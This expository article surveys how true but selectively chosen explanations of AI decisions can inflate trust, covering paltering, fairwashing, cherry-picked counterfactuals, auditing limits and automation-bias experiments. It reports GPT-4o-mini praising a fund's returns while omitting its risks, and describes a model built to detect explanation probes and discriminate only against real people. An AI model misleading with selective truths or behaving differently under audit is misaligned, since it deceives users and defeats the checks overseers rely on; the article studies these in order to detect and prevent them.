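# How explanations can be used to manipulate trust in AI

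## How a true explanation can mislead

An explanation of an AI system's output is any statement or display that tells a person why the system produced it. Banks give explanations to rejected loan applicants, shopping sites put them beside recommendations, and chatbots write them on request. The provider is whoever decides which explanation a person sees, whether a company, a designer or the AI system itself. Companies and regulators often hope that explanations will make AI systems easier to check, and so easier to trust. But a provider can also use an explanation to win trust that the system has not earned, without saying anything false.

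Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a scoring tool. An average applicant gets 67 points, and the pass mark is 60. One applicant loses 12 points for an eighteen-month gap in employment and 3 for short experience, and so fails with 52. When the applicant asks why, the employer replies that the tool considered education, experience, skills and employment history. This is true, but it leads the applicant to believe that the result reflected all four, when the gap alone was decisive. Without it, the applicant would have passed with 64. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case from credit scoring, in which the explanation lists every available fact about a customer although most of them had no effect on the decision.

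### Forms of explanation

The employer could have answered in other ways. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, which here would be minus 12 for the gap and minus 3 for experience. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the applicant would have passed without the gap. A surrogate is a model that approximates the complicated one but is simple enough for a person to follow, perhaps a rule that gaps of more than a year usually lead to rejection.

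Language models add two forms of explanation, both in ordinary prose. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, which products often summarize for users. Post-hoc text is what the model writes after its output to explain it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) treat both as "self-explanations". They argue that a model produces these explanations by the same process as its answers, without separate access to how it reached those answers.

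One decision can have several correct explanations. In the hiring case, the attribution, the counterfactual and the rule are all accurate, but they leave different impressions. Even a single method can give different results. Martens and colleagues note that running the approximate version of SHAP, a popular attribution technique, twice with different random seeds can produce different sets of "important" inputs. So the provider usually has some choice about which explanation to give.

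### False, empty and selective explanations

If the employer's letter gave weak references as the reason, but the tool never received any references, the letter would be false. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible when people find it convincing. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

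The plausibility of an explanation is poor evidence that it describes what drove the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when a language model gives a good-sounding reason, this shows that it can generate reasons but doesn't establish what drove its decision. Similarly, people will give convincing reasons for a choice even after an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome.

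An explanation's usefulness is also poor evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, yet none would be faithful. A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degree.

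The employer's actual reply was true but had a different fault. It listed what went into the tool without explaining what decided the result. Placebic explanations are the extreme case, with the form of a reason but no content.

Suppose the employer writes only that the applicant's experience was short. This is true and informative, because short experience lowered the score by 3 points. But an applicant who made up those 3 points would still fail, with 55, so someone who believed the letter might spend two years fixing the wrong problem. The letter would still pass a check of only whether experience affected the score. Martens and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but deliberately withholds that she would also have got it if she were a man. They call this cherry-picking.

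Choosing which facts to include is only one way to mislead with a true explanation. The employer could describe the gap as a matter of "recent skills", or bury it in a list of a hundred minor factors. It could also give a full account, but only after the deadline for appeals has passed.

### Paltering

The negotiation study *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. Suppose a seller's car twice failed to start in the past year. A seller who tells a buyer that the car has never had problems is lying. A seller who stays quiet when the buyer assumes this misleads by omission. A seller who palters answers a direct question about problems by saying that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

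Speakers judge paltering less harshly than listeners do. In one of the paper's experiments, 258 people recruited online imagined selling or buying such a car. The sellers paltered, and the buyers later learned what the sellers had known. On a seven-point scale combining honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceptiveness, sellers rated themselves 3.42 on average, and buyers rated them 2.49. Rogers and colleagues think that palterers focus on the truth of their words, while their targets focus on the false impression. If this carries over to AI, a company that checks whether each sentence of its explanations is true could sincerely think them fair, while customers who learned the facts would not.

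Another of the experiments suggests that the target of a palter notices little before the truth comes out. Eighty students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who secretly worked for the experimenters. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land more valuable. Some buyers admitted the plan when asked. Others paltered, saying truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property. Among sellers who heard the admission, 92% believed that the buyer planned commercial use, against 8% of those who heard the palter. The second group would also accept about $7 million less for the land. Before the experimenters revealed the truth, sellers trusted the two kinds of buyer about equally (4.67 and 5.05 out of 7, a difference that chance could explain).

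Questions later arose about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, who wrote *Artful Paltering* with four co-authors. Three of the co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who gathered the paper's data, that Gino did not help collect the data for either experiment. The fourth did not know whether she had.

AI systems can also mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, describing an investment fund's strong past returns while leaving out its high risks.

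### Manipulation and accident

Paltering implies that the speaker means to mislead, but with software, intent is often hard to determine. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) covers the deliberate case. A dark pattern is an interface designed to trick users for someone else's benefit, and Chromik and colleagues ask what one would look like in an explanation. A site might say that a recommendation is based on "factors such as" two harmless ones and omit a sensitive one, like relationship status. It might answer a simple question with seven pages of technical language. A shop might reveal the reasons for a recommendation only after the customer has placed the order. Chromik and colleagues offer these possibilities to provoke discussion, and did not measure how common or effective they are.

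*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes harm that nobody intended. In its main case, an experiment, people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, one announced its actions, and one displayed only numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each available move was. The researchers had included the unlabeled numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to impress people, but they did. Participants with a background in AI associated mathematics with intelligence, and some thought they might be able to use the numbers later. Participants without that background took the numbers' obscurity as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Because participants only watched videos, the experiment does not show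 whether people would have followed the robot's advice.

The effect on the reader can be the same in both cases because the reader sees only the display, not the designer's reasons for choosing it. The mental shortcut that turns a row of figures into an impression of competence works whatever those reasons are. As Ehsan and Riedl point out, a designer who learns of a pitfall can then exploit it deliberately. After reviewing 65 papers, Wall, Matzen and colleagues similarly argue in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* that charts and other visual displays can inflate trust in a bad model through the same design choices that help people trust a good one, whether the designer is malicious or careless.

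Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the employer tests two versions of its rejection letter and keeps the one that brings fewer appeals. If that is the vaguer letter, the employer will end up using it without anyone having decided to deceive applicants. Ehsan and Riedl would probably count some of these cases as dark patterns, since they hold that perverse incentives, such as growth at the expense of responsible stewardship, can supply the intent. The distinction matters a good deal for assigning blame but much less for measuring how an explanation affects people.

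### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is an attitude, roughly a person's belief that a system will help in a situation where it might not, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do, and that using one as a stand-in for the other risks confusion.

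Trust is unwarranted when it exceeds what the system's actual performance or fairness justifies. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) instead defines trust as warranted only if the system's real quality causes it. Good models often come with polished interfaces, because a large budget pays for both, but a user whose trust comes from the polish would keep trusting the model if it got worse. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust, secretly degrading the model, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something other than quality was sustaining it, possibly the explanation.

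Accepting wrong advice is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer without seeing explanations, then does the same with explanations for a comparable set of questions. A judgement is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
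|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
| Over-reliance rate | 15/30 = 50% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 14/70 = 20% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 15/71 = 21% | 24/87 = 28% |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 56 + 15 = 71 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

The explanations made the user more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but especially wrong ones. Over-reliance rose by 30 percentage points, while the number of correct judgements barely changed. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would have scored 70, one more than the user with explanations.

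One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. If the user's habits stay the same but the system is right 90 times out of 100, over-reliance still rises from 50% to 80%, but correct judgements also rise, from 77 to 83. With explanations, the user accepts an extra 10% of the right answers and an extra 30% of the wrong ones, so the total improves whenever the system's accuracy is above 75%. A provider with an accurate system could therefore report truthfully that explanations improved decisions, even though its users had become much worse at catching mistakes.

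The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the correct answer and drops it for the AI's wrong one. Suppose each question has two options, and the user had independently picked the AI's wrong answer on 10 of the original 30 and stuck with it. Under this stricter definition, over-reliance rises from 5 in 20 (25%) to 14 in 20 (70%). Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report over- and under-reliance separately, others that combine them, and others that look only at whether person and machine together beat the person alone.

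The user in the example may never discover the problem, because outside an experiment nobody tells users which answers are correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot was more persuasive than the always-right one, at 48% compared with 38%.

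A trust rating measures none of the quantities in the table. A user could give the system 5 out of 7 in both columns, and the rating would not show which answers the user accepted or whether those answers were right. Ratings provide some information about behaviour, but not much. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and their agreement with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even that figure is doubtful, because the correlations the paper reports for three separate groups of participants are all negative. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, notes several studies in which questionnaire responses did not match behaviour.

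People sometimes rely on AI they do not trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI answers, and complained of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on AI heavily because it was socially easier to turn to than a human expert. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, by checking people's decisions against the correctness of the advice, and 22 of the 729 results qualified.

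## Theory and computation: what a provider gains by choosing among true explanations

Economists have worked out how much a provider who never lies can gain by choosing what to reveal. They start with the case most favourable to the reader, in which the reader knows exactly what the provider wants and makes no mistakes in reasoning.

### Persuading a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full outcome. The same arithmetic applies to selling an AI system. Suppose a buyer thinks a system is fit for its purpose with probability 0.3, and will adopt it if that probability reaches 0.5. The provider wants the sale whether or not the system is fit. It chooses a test, tells the buyer exactly how the test works, and reports the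 result honestly.

Without a test, the buyer adopts nothing. With a perfect test, the buyer adopts the 30 systems in 100 that are fit. The provider does best with a lenient test, which passes every fit system and 3/7 of the unfit ones. Out of 100 systems, 30 fit ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unfit ones. A buyer who sees a pass calculates

P(fit, given a pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

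and adopts. The provider therefore sells 60 systems in 100, twice as many as are fit. It has said nothing false, and the buyer knew all along that it designed the test to maximize sales.

The test can't be any more lenient. If 35 unfit systems passed, only 30 of the 65 passing systems (46%) would be fit, and the buyer would ignore the result. In general, a buyer who starts with probability p that a system is fit, and adopts at a higher threshold t, will adopt a share p/t of systems. More demanding buyers get better tests. Someone who insisted on 0.9 would adopt only 33 in 100 systems, and about 3 of those would be unfit.

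The buyer in the original example gains nothing from the lenient test. Without it, the buyer would reject every system and be right 70 times in 100. With it, the buyer correctly adopts 30 systems and correctly rejects 40, for the same total of 70. The test is informative, since a system that fails is certainly unfit, but the buyer would have rejected that system without the test.

The buyer's trust is also warranted, because a system that passes does have the even chance of being fit that the buyer thinks it has. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, requires only that the buyer's beliefs after the test average out to the belief before it (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The provider can choose any test that meets this condition, and it chooses one that puts the buyer's belief just over the threshold as often as possible. So a person's trust can match a system's quality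 while the provider still gets all the benefit of the information.

Explanations can work like the lenient test. A provider might have its software display "consistent with similar past cases" beside an output whenever a loose criterion holds. The note would be true each time, but the provider would have chosen the criterion to encourage adoption.

The calculation depends on the provider committing to the test in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where the procedure is public, as with clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. They also prove that the provider could not do better under other rules of communication, so 60% is the most it can get from a buyer who reasons perfectly, though this limit is not guaranteed to hold for real buyers.

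### What readers infer from silence

The provider often knows the facts before deciding which to mention. Two papers from 1981 concluded that this choice gives it no extra power over rational readers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

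Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers assume an unlabelled box holds the average, 50. Then every seller with fewer than 50 leaves the box unlabelled, and the unlabelled boxes hold about 25 on average. Once buyers notice and pay for only 25, sellers with more than 25 start labelling, and the average of the remaining boxes falls to about 12. This continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and finds that a salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

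If people read explanations this way, selective ones would fail. A rejected applicant who got a vague letter would assume the most damaging reason the letter didn't rule out, so an employer with a better reason would give it.

But the result needs conditions that explanations of AI rarely meet. Grossman assumes that stating the facts costs nothing and that buyers can check a statement afterwards at no cost. He notes that a doctor could hardly explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient who hadn't spent four years in medical school. The workings of a large neural network are more like the ulcer research than the apples. Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. In another version of his model, the salesman reports only the favourable data. A loan applicant who receives one reason cannot tell how many others the bank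 could have given.

People also fall short of extreme scepticism even under good conditions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which an informed sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

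Most people who receive explanations lack feedback. Someone who applies for one loan gets one letter and may never learn what it omitted. A partial explanation is probably also harder to distrust than silence, because a reader who has received one reason is less likely to notice that another is missing. Experiments in which people saw selected explanations of AI outputs test this more directly than a disclosure game can.

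### Why one decision has many explanations

A provider can choose among true explanations only if there are several, and most AI systems allow many. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected applicant who is 25 and earns €25,000. The model would accept the same person at 35 with an income of €65,000, at 60 with €80,000, or at 70 with no change in income. All three statements are true, because each describes a change that would reverse the rejection. Changing the age to 70 alters the fewest facts, while the 35-year-old with €65,000 is closest to the applicant overall. Most programs that look for counterfactuals don't search every possibility, so a different random starting point can lead to a different answer.

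Feature attributions also vary because the methods measure different things. LIME, a popular technique, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input.

Practitioners often encounter these differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods to explain models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two methods explain the same loan denial, with bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

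Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One measure was the share of features that two methods' top lists had in common. By this measure, agreement looked fairly high for a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, but the records had only seven features and each list had five, so any two lists had to share at least three. Stricter measures showed less agreement. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

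Nobody seems to have a good way to settle these disagreements. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer. A provider's staff could therefore select explanations unintentionally. A provider that does so deliberately can usually defend the choice because, as Martens and colleagues argue, what makes an explanation good depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

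Explanations that disagree may not all be right. Krishna and colleagues suggest that as models become more complex, the methods may produce "differently false explanations". A provider who picks the most flattering attribution might therefore be picking a false one. Counterfactuals are easier to judge, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the decision changes.

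One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by letting the developer control how much the methods disagree. That would reduce the confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a provider could use the same control for its own ends.

### Earlier work on deceptive explanations

The first research on manipulating explanations mostly covered more than choosing among true ones. One example is fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. As Hinns and colleagues recount, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a provider can build a simple surrogate for its model that is both accurate and fair-looking.

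Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves ten of the women the real model rejected. The lender can truthfully advertise that the surrogate agrees with the real model 95% of the time, but the surrogate shows a gap of 10 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates when the real gap is 20.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP by changing the model itself. Both methods explain a model by feeding it altered inputs, many of them unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model that can recognize unrealistic inputs can treat them fairly and discriminate only against real people, so the explanation describes the fair behaviour.

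This attack is falsification, because the explanation is wrong about the decisions that matter. Fairwashing is closer to selection, because the provider picks from many surrogates that are about equally accurate and reports its choice's accuracy truthfully. But that surrogate is still wrong about some decisions, always in the provider's favour. A provider who selects among valid counterfactuals doesn't need to misstate anything.

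Later work had partial success in detecting fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how fair or unfair surrogates of similar accuracy can look, which shows how much room the provider had to choose. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compared a surrogate's accuracy across groups of people. This would work in the lender example, where the surrogate is right about every man but only 90% of women. But the lender could instead have approved five more women and rejected five more men. The gap would again be 10 points, and the surrogate would be 95% accurate for both groups, so an auditor would have to look at the direction of the errors to notice the problem. Some difference in accuracy between groups is also normal in a surrogate built honestly, and Hinns and colleagues report that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

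### Cherry-picking a true counterfactual

Hinns and colleagues give the first precise definition of cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. A provider's specification consists of one or more models, one or more methods for generating explanations, and a criterion for ranking the results, such as "fewest changes". Running every method on every model produces the possible explanations for a given person, which are then ranked by the criterion, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first.

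Their main example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000, whose loan application the model rejects. Each of the five available counterfactuals would lead to acceptance. The table ranks them by the number of facts they change, breaking ties by order in the list, and then by distance from the real applicant.

| | Applicant who would be accepted | Facts changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
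|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000, male, temporary contract, age 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| B | €30,000, female, permanent contract, age 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| C | €26,000, female, permanent contract, age 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| D | €35,000, male, temporary contract, age 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| E | €30,000, male, permanent contract, age 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the provider's criterion is the fewest changes, it should give explanation A, which reveals that gender played a part. The provider would rather not reveal this, so it picks C from the list and then searches for a criterion that ranks C first.

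The provider can justify choosing C by its distance from the applicant. It rescales income and age so that the lowest value in the example counts as 0 and the highest as 1, and it counts a change of gender or contract as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for A and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for C, so C is slightly nearer. The provider tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with €1,000 more income, a permanent contract and one more year of age, and tells any auditor that it always reports the nearest counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance" because the provider leaves out the criterion it really used.

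Distance is a standard criterion, and an auditor would have no particular reason to object to it. But using it involves further choices, such as the income scale, which covers a range of €10,000 in the example. If it covered €20,000, A would score 1.011 and C 1.021, and the explanation that mentions gender would come first again. A provider could therefore get the explanation it wanted by adjusting the scale, without changing the criterion.

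A lender can have an innocent reason to prefer C, since an applicant may be able to get a permanent contract but can't act on advice to be a man. The lender might sincerely decide to report only changes that people can make. If it adopted that rule beforehand and followed it, C would not be cherry-picked under the definition, but the applicant would still not learn that the model used her gender. The definition covers a provider breaking its own rule, which is different from misleading someone. Hinns and colleagues accept this limit, since they assume that the rule is sound and leave open what makes it so.

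An explanation that avoids a sensitive fact is often easy to find. Hinns and colleagues cite 2024 work by Brughmans, Melis and Martens, who found that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from can frequently include or leave out a particular feature.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues next tested what an outside auditor who suspects cherry-picking could find. They used Adult, a standard dataset drawn from US census records, and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. In the tests, the provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status.

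In the best case, the auditor has full access to the provider's code, models, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and stated criterion, and can rerun everything to check whether each explanation ranks first. This caught the provider when it claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, because its explanations were often not the nearest. When the provider claimed to minimize the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Many explanations tie on that criterion, so the provider could usually find an acceptable one with the same score.

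Given those numbers, the size of the audit seems to matter a great deal. If 8% of cases are revealing, a random sample of 10 will miss them all about 43% of the time (0.92 to the tenth power). An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is a small number for a regulator but far more than a single rejected applicant will ever see. A larger sample wouldn't help against a provider who chose a criterion that its explanations satisfy every time.

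With partial access, the auditor lacks some component, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared runs in which DiCE could change any fact with restricted runs in which it could not change the sensitive ones. Using 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, they produced 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes, even though it had fewer options. This can happen because DiCE swaps in random values from other people's records and stops at the first combination that works, so a narrower search may find a short answer sooner. An auditor who took a poor score as a sign of cherry-picking would often suspect the wrong provider.

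An auditor may still be able to detect the selection. In the other 75 pairs the restricted search did no better than the unrestricted one, so there is a pattern, but one run is not enough to see it. The comparison also uses only general measures of quality. An auditor could instead count how often the explanations mention sex or marital status. If honest runs mentioned them in one explanation out of ten, the chance that 100 independent explanations would never do so is about 1 in 38,000. The auditor would need to know which facts to count and be able to run the procedure for comparison. Someone who can query the model could ignore the explanations and change only an applicant's sex to see whether the decision changes. That would not prove that the provider had selected its explanations, but it would reveal any effect of sex on the decision that the selection was hiding.

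At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because rejected applicants have pooled their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable if nothing about the procedure is fixed. If the provider could have used any model and any method, it could have produced any possible explanation, so all of them count as alternatives. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no alternative ranks higher than the explanation reported, and no general procedure can do this.

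The assumption is extreme, since it admits methods that no one would use, including one that prints the same sentence for everybody. Hinns and colleagues point out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the set of distinct explanations is finite, though usually enormous. Detecting cherry-picking is therefore logically possible, and it can take much less work than ruling it out, because an auditor needs to find only one better-ranked alternative. The proof mainly shows that an auditor cannot certify that a provider did not cherry-pick.

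The proof also depends heavily on leaving the ranking criterion unspecified. If the auditor knew the criterion and every conceivable explanation were allowed, almost any real explanation would count as cherry-picked, because some conceivable alternative would score higher. When the criterion is unknown, the provider can always name one that ranks its own choice first. The practical lesson is therefore narrower than the word "undetectable" suggests, namely that an auditor can't check an explanation against a criterion nobody has stated.

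If a provider commits to even part of a procedure, an auditor can check its explanations against that commitment. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear model, in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If the bank tells women that they needed a higher income and men that they needed a lower one, its statement about the model must be false, because in a linear model extra income pushes everyone in the same direction. Many retail banks use simple scoring models of this kind. This check can expose a lie about the model, but a bank that described its model truthfully could still choose which true reason to give.

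### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because the evidence left in the explanations is so weak, Hinns and colleagues would rather restrict the provider beforehand. They want providers to disclose the whole specification, including every setting, every seed and the limit on computation. That limit should be set in search steps, because a time limit gives different results on faster machines. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should dictate the seeds, or the provider should combine results from many seeds. They also call for shared standards in fields such as banking, so that lenders don't each invent their own criterion.

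Publishing a procedure after the fact is a much weaker safeguard. An auditor who reruns it and gets the same explanation learns that the procedure could have produced that explanation, but not whether the provider tried twenty other procedures and discarded them. The provider needs to commit to a procedure before seeing the results. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before recruiting patients for the same reason.

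A provider can keep its advantage even if it commits to a procedure early. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the provider commits to its test in advance, describes it openly and reports every result, yet it still sells twice as many systems as are fit, because it designed the test. Similarly, a lender that wanted to keep gender out of its letters could try the distance criterion on old applications, find that it seldom brings gender up, and then register it on the first day. Fixing the procedure stops a provider from choosing an explanation for each applicant, but only a standard that someone else writes would stop it from choosing the rule.

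## Experiments on automation bias and ordinary explanations

To tell how much a provider gains in practice by choosing its explanations, researchers need to know how people treat automated advice when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Experiments since the 1990s show that people often follow automated advice even when it is wrong, and that ordinary explanations don't reliably prevent this.

### Automation bias

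Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always right, and warned the first group that the aid was very reliable but could fail.

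An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. Students did this 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted the aid.

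As in the earlier worked example, the aid improved the students' total score even though they caught fewer mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to cover the same experiment and gives results for all 100 events. The aid was right on 88 of them, and students who had it handled about 11 more of these than students who didn't. On the other 12, they handled about 6 fewer. Overall, they scored 88.7, against 83.7 without the aid. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided students did better, which fits these figures only for the events where the aid failed.

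The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66.

Trained pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They then wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

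Simple remedies had little effect. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding another crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with each recommendation reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

### Advice in place of "I don't know"

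People seem to defer to chatbots, which answer in fluent prose, at least as readily as they did to the cockpit aid, which gave short prompts without reasons. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that one language model almost always got wrong, and they let people decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

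When no money was at stake, people with access to the model answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with the model averaged 75.9 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and kept what they had if they declined to answer. In the last of these, the model's answer appeared automatically, and people playing for money declined 7% of the time with AI and 39% without it. Based on the average results, someone with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 4 cents.

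Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know that, and it isn't foolish to trust a kind of tool that is usually right about other things. Newer models the researchers tried were often correct on five of the six questions. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as completely when the AI is usually right, or whether that would do them much harm.

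### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation could counteract automation bias by showing people where the AI went wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions), so each had a chance to correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that influenced the AI's answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

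Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. The effect depended on whether the AI was right. An explanation of its answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's errors by 5%, perhaps because most people could spot those errors without help.

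Participants had better conditions for learning than most users of AI, because they found out after every question whether they had been right and earned more for accuracy. Even so, among those who mentioned using the explanations, only 17% on the review tasks and 2% on the law questions said they had used them to check the AI.

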